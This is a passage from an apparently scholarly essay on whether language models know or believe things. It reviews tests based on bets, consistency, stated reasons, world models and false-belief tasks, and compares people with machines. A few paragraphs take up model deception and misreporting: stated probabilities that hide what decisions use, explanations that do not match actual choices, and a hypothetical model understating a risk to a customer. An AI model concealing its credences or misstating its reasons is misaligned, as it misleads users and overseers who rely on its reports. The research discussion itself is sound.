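Critics have objected that such results are indistinguishable from data leakage, in which a model repeats something from its training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters defend their findings but agree that more work is needed. The models may well have learned from text that repeating a winning choice is a good strategy, but an agent could not have learned from text what its last five partners had played. This is a small difficulty for Collins, since the agents picked up their group's practice by taking part in it. But the practice was not tacit, because anyone could have explained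 it to a newcomer in one sentence.

The experiment is weak evidence of relationships. The prompt asked each agent to predict a player's next move, as if it were watching the game from outside. Agents had no information about who their partners were, so they could not recognise one they had met before, let alone hold it to a commitment. The points they lost were numbers in a prompt. When an agent kept giving the wrong letter, the others could not ask it why, and could only lose points or switch letters. People also arrive at conventions in laboratory versions of this game, but that alone does not show that the players have got to know each other.

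### When interaction becomes a relationship

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that interaction is not enough for a social relationship. Banks' computers exchange millions of messages a day, respond to one another's errors and keep records for years, but they have no social relationships with one another. On this view, Alice's exchanges with her assistant differ only in that they are in English and Alice has feelings about them.

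The reply is fair, but the sceptic should be able to say what would count as a relationship. Otherwise no AI system could ever turn out to have one, whatever it did. Promises suggest an answer, because a promise is made *to* someone. If Alice's assistant has merely stored a preference for paved roads, it should drop the preference whenever anyone gives it a good enough reason, but if it has promised her that it will stick to them, only she can release it. Suppose her brother, who is sharing the trip, tells the assistant to forget about paved roads because the dirt track is quicker. An assistant that treated this as a promise to Alice would answer that it had to ask her first. If she said she no longer minded, it would plan the quicker route.

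The test is whether the assistant keeps a promise days later, when nobody has mentioned it and breaking it would make the task easier. The assistant should also admit it if it has already broken the promise, and should still treat the promise as binding when told to play someone else. Asking it how promises work would not test this, since it has read many stories about them. Groups of agents could be tested in the same way if they were given names and allowed to talk. When one agent breaks an agreement, the others might just adjust, as they did in the letter game, or they might demand an explanation from that agent and trust it less until they get a good one.

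Someone who agrees with Sambrotta that performance is never sufficient would call even a perfect result a simulation. But a bank's computer would fail at the first step, and many of today's assistants might too. If a sceptic expects them to fail, others can check that prediction.

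## Turning "know" and "believe" into tests

The test for promises is an operational definition, which specifies what test result counts as having the thing defined. Under this test, an assistant counts as bound by its promise to Alice if it behaves in the required ways, which leaves open what a promise really is.

Driving tests work the same way. Examiners who disagree about what makes a good driver can still agree on who has passed. But a good driver may fail from nerves, and a bad one who has memorised the route may pass. If the government changed the test, different people would count as competent even though nobody drove differently. An operational definition therefore does not claim to capture everything the ordinary word means, and its value depends on how well the test fits its purpose.

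This trade-off is worthwhile for research because philosophers are unlikely to settle soon whether knowledge and belief require social relationships. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" already lets followers of Brandom and Dennett investigate the same chatbot together, but they also need a way to measure quasi-beliefs, which an operational definition provides.

### Five definitions of knowledge

The simplest test of knowledge is to have a model fill in a blank. Many researchers count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that answers "Berlin" here may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn to philosophy to decide what else a test should require. They take five definitions, each credited to a philosopher,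 and translate them for language models:

| Philosopher | A model knows a claim if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | the claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that rules it out | Measure the model's confidence in the claim, its consequences and statements that conflict with it |
| Robert Nozick | the claim is true, and the model believes it with justification | Measure confidence, then trace the belief to training text that states the claim or to sound reasoning |
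| Timothy Williamson | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Find the bank and see what it contains |
| Linda Zagzebski | the claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | Trace the answer to reliable text and show that the model can tell such text from unreliable text |
| J. L. Austin | the model probably has a true belief in the claim and in the relevant things that follow from it | As for Sartwell, but check only relevant consequences and require most of them, not all |

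Some of these labels are loose. Nozick is better known for the idea that someone who knows something would not believe it if it were false. Williamson argues that we cannot break knowledge down into belief plus other conditions, but he also holds that only truths can be known, and a bank could contain falsehoods. If the bank is whatever the model outputs, every confident error counts as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues recommend using other definitions.

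Their main example shows how the other definitions can give different results. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so on Sartwell's definition the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. When they asked it to explain step by step, it gave good reasons, such as that platypuses produce milk, so on Nozick's definition it did know. It also knew on Austin's definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

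The charge of contradiction is harsh, because the model's remark about mammals may have been a generalization. People say that birds fly without denying that penguins are birds. The model's step-by-step answer included the statement that platypuses belong to a group of egg-laying mammals. Asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs would have been fairer.

Sartwell's definition, as translated, is also too demanding for people. Anyone who knew the basic rules of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Austin's version is more practical, but someone has to decide which consequences are relevant. If Alice is driving to Burundi, BOT should be able to tell her which way to turn at a junction. Other consequences matter if she is writing about the region's climate, so BOT might pass for one purpose and fail for the other.

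The difference between Nozick's definition and Zagzebski's is easiest to see when an answer is correct by luck. Suppose BOT learned that Burundi is south of Rwanda from a forged atlas whose author was guessing. Researchers could trace the answer to a text that states it, which is enough for the Nozick test. For the Zagzebski test, they would also have to check whether the source was reliable and whether the model could tell.

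None of the five tests checks whether the model has social relationships. Zagzebski's account comes closest to requiring them, because she describes intellectual virtues as properties of persons and a virtuous act as one that imitates what virtuous persons do. The test based on her account keeps the aim at truth but omits the reference to persons.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Most of the philosophers (62%) and computer scientists (57%) agreed with Zagzebski's definition, which is one of the hardest to test. Austin's definition is closer to what researchers already do, but 60% of the philosophers disagreed with it, perhaps because the survey described such knowledge as "useful".

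When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups thought language models could have knowledge in theory. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and the models they had in mind are now old. Still, the survey suggests that writers and readers understand "the model knows p" differently.

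### A ball on a box

A model could pass all these tests by learning many related sentences. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, therefore ask what a model uses to produce its answers. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier.

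Someone who pictures the objects should get both questions right, because only the words have changed. GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, given its training text. This works well for common phrases and less well for rare ones.

Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to work out the task from a prompt and give answers that are usually relevant and roughly true. Worldly knowledge also requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of things and how they affect one another. A person's world model includes the fact that balls roll, so she can answer the question in either wording.

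A network trained on text might acquire a world model if this helps it predict the text. The best evidence is the network trained on Othello games. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board position, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. But it had learned from more than a million examples of a game with only 64 squares. One study of language models trained on ordinary text compared the arrangement of colours inside a model with the way people perceive them, and found a correlation of only about 0.2, although people often write about colours.

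Yildirim and Paul suggest that because a detailed world model takes more resources to learn, a network in training will tend to acquire only as much detail as its common tasks require. A rough model is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a more detailed one. Similarly, people planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls that don't affect it.

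A test of knowledge should therefore describe the same situation in different words and vary how much detail the answer needs. BOT may be able to tell Alice that Burundi is to the south, but not which side of the car the morning sun will be on as she drives there. The ball and the box are no longer a good test, because later models may have read about them. Worldly knowledge also doesn't require contact with other people. The walker on the hillside needs a world model of slopes and trees even if she has never met anyone.

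### Working out a credence from bets

Suppose Alice wants to find out how sure Bob is that Burundi is south of Rwanda. She could ask him, but he might exaggerate, so she offers him bets instead. A bet gains him *g* points if the claim is true and loses him *l* points if it is false. If his credence is *c*, his expected gain is *c* × *g* and his expected loss is (1 − *c*) × *l*. The bet is worth taking when the gain is larger, which happens when

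*c* > *l* ÷ (*l* + *g*)

Bob accepts a bet that would gain him 2 or lose him 3, so his credence is above 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. He refuses one that would gain him 1 or lose him 4, so his credence is below 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

Alice can now predict how he will respond to some bets she has not yet offered. A bet that wins 1 or loses 1 is worth taking if his credence is above 0.5, so he should accept it. One that wins 1 or loses 9 requires a credence above 0.9, so he should refuse. One that wins 3 or loses 7 requires a credence above 0.7. She can't tell whether he will take that one, but his answer will narrow the range. If he accepts the bet that wins 1 or loses 9 after refusing one that wins 1 or loses 4, no single credence explains his choices.

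She can offer BOT the same bets. The method assumes that the bettor wants points and cares equally about each one. If Bob hates losing, he will refuse some good bets and seem less sure than he is. A model may have no use for the winnings, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out. Researchers can tell it in the prompt what to aim for, but then its choices also depend on how well it follows instructions.

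Wilder's blog essay *do llms have beliefs* connects this method with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it acts as if it assigned a probability to each possibility and a value to each outcome, then chose what does best on average. We can call those probabilities its beliefs. Wilder stresses coherence because being predictable is not enough, and because any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange combination of beliefs and desires. For example, if BOT refused every bet, someone could say that it believed points were poisonous.

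One way to check coherence is to present the same decision in different forms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives several forms from a single probability threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a model might be offered insurance that costs 100 and pays 400 if some event happens, or a bet on the event that gains 300 or loses 100. Both are worth taking if the event is more than 25% likely. A model that buys the insurance but refuses the bet is responding to something besides its credence. The researchers ask for the probability separately, in a prompt that doesn't mention actions or payoffs, and average five answers.

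*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) uses a test that works whatever the system wants. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends screening half of them. If many more of that half than of the other half turn out to have it, the model's decisions must have used information that its stated probability left out. A rational agent that behaved like this would, in the paper's words, "know more than they say", and its stated probabilities could not be its real credences.

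### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder combined these ideas in a larger test of nine models, including Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.6 Terra and three sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases.

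Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. In three, it had to judge how likely the claim was, for example as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen required a decision. One was whether to screen a patient if missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Another was whether to take a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not. By the formula above, the answer to both should be "yes" if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

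The researchers then tried to explain all sixteen answers by a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief:

1. Using most of the cases, they estimated how the answer to each question depended on this number. A higher number could only make "yes" more likely.
2. For each new case, they inferred the number from some of the model's answers.
3. They used it to predict the model's other answers and compared the predictions with what it had said.

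Suppose a model calls the disease "somewhat likely" and gives it a probability of 35%. The hidden number will probably be close to 0.35, and the predicted choice is to accept the bet that gains 4 and loses 1.

The predictions were good for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder took pairs of cases that a model had answered differently and measured how often the predictions ranked them correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for these models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They also accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. The results were much worse for less capable models and broadly improved with general capability.

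The predictions for the best models stayed accurate when the researchers applied what they had learned from two subjects to the third, or from two ways of framing a decision to another. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. In most cases, asking all sixteen questions added little, because a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power for the best models. These models also came close to passing Yamin's test.

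Weaker models were more affected by framing, and often said yes only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have degrees of belief, but don't reliably turn them into numbers or follow the rule in the prompt. Another possible explanation is a general reluctance to bet, which many people also show.

This is good evidence that talk of a model's beliefs reflects more than the habits of human readers. If it reflected only those habits, it would be hard to explain why it predicts the behavior of capable models so much better than that of weak ones. But the researchers did not put the models under pressure, so their results are compatible with those of Sokol and colleagues.

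A simple risk calculator could also do very well on part of this test. Suppose a program worked out each patient's chance of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then used the result to answer all sixteen questions. One number would predict its answers almost perfectly, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. The calculator could not answer questions about werewolves, though, while the language models gave coherent answers about three unrelated subjects. An interpretationist can treat this as a difference in degree. Someone who accepts the social requirement will say that neither the calculator nor the language models have beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still say this.

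Smolin and Wilder also found that, in the two models they checked, about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had already written. If Alice wants to predict what the assistant in her present conversation will do, she should therefore ask that assistant rather than one in a new conversation. Answers from a new conversation would still help, because both use the same network.

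### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model can have stable tendencies and still be wrong about them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can say what drives their choices. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Neither drug was better in every way, so the model always had to make a trade-off. It also had to name the quality that mattered most. Two other sets used the same structure for public policies and software.

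The researchers used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight a model gave to each quality. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2, safety 1.5 and durability 1, and the two drugs are equal on adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, but drug B is two levels better on safety and one on durability. A gets 2 points and B gets 3 + 1, or 4, so the researchers would predict that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety. If it chooses B but gives "durability" as the reason, its choice matches the prediction but its stated reason does not.

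On new problems, the weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The reason a model gave matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. The same model did no better overall when asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each quality was.

Some of the mismatches are minor, because if safety and durability matter almost equally, either is a fair answer. The stated reason disagreed with the leading reason in 42% of cases in the quarter where the leading reason was least distinct, compared with 11% in the quarter where it was clearest. But a model could match the inferred reason fairly often just by naming any quality on which its chosen option was better, so 61% is less impressive than it may seem.

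The researchers also looked at 314 cases where the two reasons differed and removed the information about one quality at a time. The decision changed in 59.2% of cases when they removed the quality inferred from earlier choices, and in 36.0% when they removed the one the model had named. So in these cases the record of past choices was usually a better guide than the model's explanation.

The models' reasons were not random either, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of what Schwitzgebel's superficialism would count as belief, limited to decisions of this kind. They tested small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, on artificial choices, so larger models may explain themselves better. The results also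 varied a lot. GPT-5-mini's reasons matched 85.2% of the time when it reasoned before choosing between policies, while GPT-5-nano's matched only 36.8% of the time when it chose between software options without reasoning first.

These results are a problem for the test based on Nozick's definition. Fierro and colleagues accepted the model's step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals as its justification because the steps were correct. But those steps may have had nothing to do with the model's original answer. A better test would remove the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. For example, if BOT says it relied on a map, Alice could ask again without the map, or with one that shows Uganda in the south.

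### Whether the tests change the subject

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes a speaker explaining how to study a model's medical decisions from its reported beliefs. An audience member interrupts to ask why the speaker must use the word "beliefs", since it isn't clear that language models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent, because people's answers depend on how researchers ask.

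That reply shows that inconsistent answers are not unique to machines, but it does not address the deeper objection that these tests measure something other than belief. Alice asked whether BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and the researcher tells her which bets BOT will take. A follower of Brandom would say this leaves out what matters most, which is whether BOT has committed itself to the claim and can answer for it.

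The objection is right about the word "believe," but researchers can reply that they don't need to use it. A hospital that wants to use a model for kidney screening needs to know whether the model's decisions fit its stated probabilities, and it can test this without deciding what belief is. If it later turns out that only members of a community have beliefs, researchers can keep their results and predictions, because only the label was wrong.

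Behavioural tests can also help people who think belief is an internal state. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle questions about belief by themselves. Probes still have to satisfy conditions such as coherence and use. A well-defined pattern of choices also gives researchers something specific to explain in terms of an internal state.

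The tests do change the subject when someone draws a conclusion from the ordinary word that the test does not support. Suppose a model gives a customer a low estimate of some risk, but its bets fit a much higher credence. It would be natural to say that the model lied. That suggests that it meant to mislead the customer and perhaps that it deserves blame, and neither follows from the bets. Researchers can avoid this by reporting exactly what they found and which system they tested. For the claim that Burundi is south of Rwanda, "the model knows it" could become one of these:

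| What someone found | More exact statement |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | "The model answered this question correctly." |
| Correct answers in different wordings and on related questions | "The model was right about this in 19 of 20 wordings and on 17 of 20 related questions." |
| A consistent set of choices | "The assistant's bets fit a credence between 0.6 and 0.8." |
| An answer that changed when someone changed the map | "The agent's answer depended on the map it consulted." |
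| An internal state that tracks the claim and affects the answers | "Changing this state changed what the network said about the border." |
| A correction after a good objection, and none after a bad one | "In this conversation, the assistant revised its claim only when it had a reason to." |

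## Comparing what people and machines know

The same questions can measure different things in a person and in a machine, so even exact statements like these don't make the two easy to compare. If BOT is right about Burundi in 19 of 20 wordings and Bob in only 12, Alice can't conclude from these scores alone that BOT knows the answer better than Bob does.

Suppose Bob and BOT take the same quiz of 100 questions. Bob first reads the instructions and tries two practice questions. He answers from memory, and by question 80 he is tired. BOT gets each question in a new conversation, without practice, and may answer in a form the examiner doesn't accept. But it never tires, and the whole question stays in its input while it answers. It may also have learned the quiz's answers from its training text. If the questions are about capitals and borders, this is hardly unfair, because Bob also learned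 such facts by reading or hearing them. If they are puzzles meant to test reasoning and BOT has learned the answers, the quiz in effect tests its memory instead.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem with infants and apes long before anyone faced it with chatbots. They deal with it mainly by using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which he introduced in linguistics. Competence is the underlying knowledge that explains an ability, and performance is what someone does when a particular situation calls for that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, but she knows the past tense of "swim".

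Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should take the same care with machines as with babies and animals, by distinguishing what they know from what they manage to do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they only have to watch, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they know things fall but have poor control of their hands. The distinction can also help confirm that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

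Firestone recommends making comparisons fair by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. An example of the second comes from image recognition. A network labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that it could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance.

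Recent writers apply the distinction to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bare model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings. It also points out that people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

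Not everyone agrees that the distinction carries over to machines. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually attribute this to limited working memory rather than a gap in people's grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. That may be right about grammar, but Millière and Buckner report that models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering consistently do better on reasoning problems, so more time or memory does matter for some tasks.

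A more practical worry is that anyone can excuse any failure as a problem of "mere performance". The excuse is useful only when researchers can remove the supposed obstacle. If the failure disappears once they remove it, the excuse was good. If the failure remains, as Nim's did, they have some reason to think the competence is missing.

### The person on the other side

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against what he calls anthropofabulation, which means scoring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. In some studies, for example, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees dealt with strangers behind Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked how much the lap might have helped. Buckner leaves language out of his discussion, but he says the same biases occur there. The study of models under pressure had no human participants,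 so readers have to imagine how steadfast people would be and may overestimate it.

Buckner is also suspicious of words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics say that a learner has "really" learned something only if she can use formal definitions to justify it. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. Buckner complains that such words let critics demand more whenever a machine meets their standard.

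Supporters of the social requirement can say that BOT doesn't "really" know anything without making this mistake, because they have a definite condition in mind, and a person raised among others meets it. They would be making the mistake if they kept adding to the condition whenever a machine seemed to meet it.

### An invented ranking

Even under fair conditions, a researcher has to decide which score to call knowledge. In this table, which uses invented figures, a person and a model each answer 100 questions. The examiner then rewords the questions, and finally challenges the answers without giving a good reason to change them. Each row counts only questions that the test-taker also got right in the rows above.

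| What counts as knowing | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 70 | 90 |
| Also right when reworded | 65 | 75 |
| Also right after a challenge | 60 | 50 |

The model leads by 20 on first answers and by 10 after rewording, but the person leads by 10 once the answers must survive a challenge. Depending on the measure, one could truthfully report that the model knows more or less than the person.

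Another possible measure is the share of initially correct answers that each kept to the end, but it rewards caution too much. Someone who answered only the ten easiest questions and never changed an answer would score 100%. The person kept 60 of 70 correct answers, or 86%, and the model kept 50 of 90, or 56%. On this measure, the person is ahead even at the rewording stage, with 93% against 83%.

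The right choice depends on what the score is for. Alice mainly needs the first row if she wants a quick answer she can check on a map, but she needs the third if she plans to argue with BOT about the route all the way to the border. The scores in the third row also depend on how the examiner challenged the person and the model. If the person faced one mild objection and the model faced twenty rounds of insistence, the scores of 60 and 50 come from different tests.

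### Where Sean looks for his book

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether exposure to language alone could teach a system to keep track of what others believe. They gave people and a machine the same written version of the false-belief test.

In one passage, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back, and the passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the". The correct next word is "box", because Sean didn't see the move. In a matching version, he watches Anna move the book, so the correct next word is "basket".

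Trott and colleagues wrote 12 such stories themselves, so the stories could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Each had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in what Sean saw, which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said what Sean thinks or only where he goes to get the book.

The researchers recruited 1,156 people online. Each read one passage, then turned to a new page and completed the last sentence with a single word. The researchers also gave GPT-3 each passage separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two places. People were right 82.7% of the time and GPT-3 74.5%. When GPT-3 had to produce a word itself, which is closer to what people did, it scored 73.4%. What Sean had seen also affected people's answers in ways that GPT-3's probabilities could not explain.

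The human score depends on which participants are included. Everyone also answered two questions about where the object really was at the start and at the end, and 513 people got at least one wrong. Trott and colleagues excluded them, along with non-native speakers and people whose answer named neither place, which left 613. If they had excluded only answers that named neither place, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

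Trott and colleagues had good reasons to prefer the higher figure, 82.7%. They had set the exclusion rule in advance, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that many people had hardly read the story. But GPT-3 also failed at least one check question on 14% of the items, and its score of 74.5% apparently includes those items. The human figure is therefore closer to a measure of competence, while GPT-3's measures only performance.

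GPT-3 also leaned towards the original place when the last sentence said what Sean "thinks", and towards the true place when it said where he "goes". Writers often say that someone "thinks" something when he is wrong, so a model could learn this bias from text without any grasp of what Sean saw. The bias would help with some passages and hurt with others.

These results are now dated. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2024 in which later models matched people on similar tests, and others in which trivial changes to a familiar puzzle made models fail. Those studies used different materials, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's 74.5%.

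*CogGym* (2026) makes a broader and more recent comparison, using 258 experiments that psychologists had already run on people. They cover reasoning about minds, causes, morality, language and physical objects. Only 11 reported how accurate people were. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eleven experiments are too few to show that the two are equally good, and a model may have learned about published experiments from its training text. Still, people averaged well below 100%, and Buckner wants researchers to remember that people make such errors.

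### "Do I believe that?"

KaBLE, the test by Suzgun and colleagues that includes the questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", uses 13,000 questions in 13 tasks to check whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models instead of the original 15. GPT-4o acknowledged the user's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true but only 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

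A score of 14.4% is puzzling because the question contains the answer, and a model that can solve difficult mathematical problems can presumably find it there. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gives a plausible explanation, which is that when models are asked whether the user believes a claim, they check whether the claim is true instead.

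Nguyen and Salim gave ten models with public weights 1,000 of the KaBLE statements, half of them false. They replaced "I believe" with 17 other expressions and measured how much better the models did on true statements than on false ones. The gap was 28 percentage points with "I believe" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false statements. They also had trouble with "I am 100% confident" that they did not have with "I am 80% confident". A single figure for how well a model recognises beliefs therefore depends heavily on which expression the test uses.

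The models' written reasoning supports the explanation. In about 43% of sampled passages, the models mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, those passages led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This difference could come from the prompts that lead to fact-checking rather than from the fact-checking itself, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models not to check the facts, and fell to 37.2% when they told the models to check them.

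Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but get confused about the task, a typical case of competence without performance. This is probably right, but the correct answer is always "yes", so any instruction that made models more agreeable would also raise their scores. They guarded against this in another experiment by reducing the attention that a model paid to the statement while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy about what the user believed rose from 59% to 71% on false statements, while accuracy about whether the statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. A tendency to agree would have lowered the second score more. But most of the other models showed little or no such effect. The simplest remedy, which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work, would be to include questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that p. Do I *not* believe that p?"

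Nguyen and Salim gave these questions only to models. Most people would presumably say "yes" when asked about their own beliefs, but in KaBLE the "I" is someone other than the person answering. A person who reads "I am certain that Burundi is north of Rwanda. Am I certain of that?" might well reply, "You shouldn't be," which an examiner would mark wrong. Until people take the same items under the same instructions, nobody can say how far below the human level 64.4% is. Nguyen and Salim also did not test the leading commercial models, so their results may not hold for them.

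### Knowing a fact and knowing who knows it

A quiz about borders tests whether someone knows facts, while Sean's book and the KaBLE questions about belief test whether someone can keep track of what another person believes. A person can do either without the other. A three-year-old who fails the false-belief test may still know where the toy is. Alice may know that Bob thinks Burundi is to the south and that her brother thinks it is to the north, without knowing which of them is right.

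Disabling part of a network can also impair its ability to report what other people believe while largely sparing its ability to report facts, or the reverse. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that an automated research system designed and ran. In one, a model read that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then had to say either where James believes it is or where it really is, which is New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, a small model, switching off a single attention head cut accuracy about other people's beliefs from 86% to 34%, while the model still got the facts right 71% of the time. Switching off some other heads cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21%, and accuracy about beliefs rose to 100%.

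The perfect score is weak evidence of belief tracking, because with those heads off, the model may be repeating whichever place the text has just mentioned. That would give the right answer about James and the wrong one about the final. A system can therefore get a perfect score on a test of belief tracking without distinguishing beliefs from facts. To rule this out, a test has to ask about both beliefs and facts, and count a case as passed only if both answers are right.

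To be a good informant in Craig's sense, BOT would have to be right about Burundi and also notice when Alice's question rests on a mistake, such as her belief that she is already across the border. High quiz scores are no evidence that it can notice such mistakes.

### What a fair comparison requires

Anyone who wants to say that a machine knows more or less than people do should meet at least these conditions:

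- Both take the same questions. If the questions test reasoning, they are new ones that nobody has published.
- Both get instructions that make the task clear, and the same chance to practise.
- The examiner decides whether notes, searching and extra time are allowed, and allows them to both or to neither.
- Both answer in the same way. If the model only has to choose between two places, so do the people.
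- The rule for throwing out careless answers applies to both, and the scores appear with and without it.
- The right answers vary, so that agreeing with everything or repeating the last place mentioned earns no credit.
- Any challenge follows the same script for both, and includes good objections as well as bad ones.
- The examiner says in advance which score will count as knowledge, and compares the model with how people actually did.

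Testing people and machines under equal conditions can conflict with Firestone's advice to give each test-taker a task that suits it. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because they would learn nothing from paying a rat in dollars, even though that would be equal treatment. People may need breaks that a model does not, and a bare model may need a test based on probabilities because it can't follow instructions. When equal and suitable conditions differ, researchers can run the test both ways and report both results.

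Some differences will remain in any comparison between people and machines. Trott and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text contained about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use GPT-3 to explain how children learn, but much less to Alice, who wants to know whether BOT is right about the border.

Someone who accepts the social requirement could approve of every item on the list and still object to what such a test leaves out, for Bob as well as for BOT. To make the test fair to the machine, the examiner seats Bob alone, forbids him to ask a friend and forgets his answers once she has counted them. On Brandom's account, this removes what makes him a knower, because nobody will hold him to his answers. Collins would add that a written exam favours a system that learned from writing.

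An examiner could meet part of this objection by extending the test. She could return a week later, remind each test-taker of an answer, present evidence against it and see whether they correct everything that depended on it. BOT could also take this part if its app kept a record. To address Collins's view, she could let Bob and BOT listen to a group of experts for a month, then ask about something the group has discussed but never written down.

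Others hold that no test result could show that language models track beliefs, because of what the models are, for example because they are not embedded in a social environment. Trott and colleagues call this view "axiomatic rejection". If it is true, GPT-3's success on the false-belief test shows only that the test is flawed. Psychologists have used such tests as evidence that infants and apes understand belief, so that evidence would also be in doubt.

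Tomer Ullman suggests that the test may be valid for people but not for models. Interpreting the same result differently for different groups can be reasonable. A pregnancy test detects a hormone that some tumours also produce, so if a man tests positive, his doctor should look for a tumour rather than conclude that he is pregnant. She can do this because she has independent grounds for ruling out pregnancy. To dismiss a machine's score in the same way, supporters of the social requirement need independent grounds for thinking that a system without relationships cannot know or believe anything.
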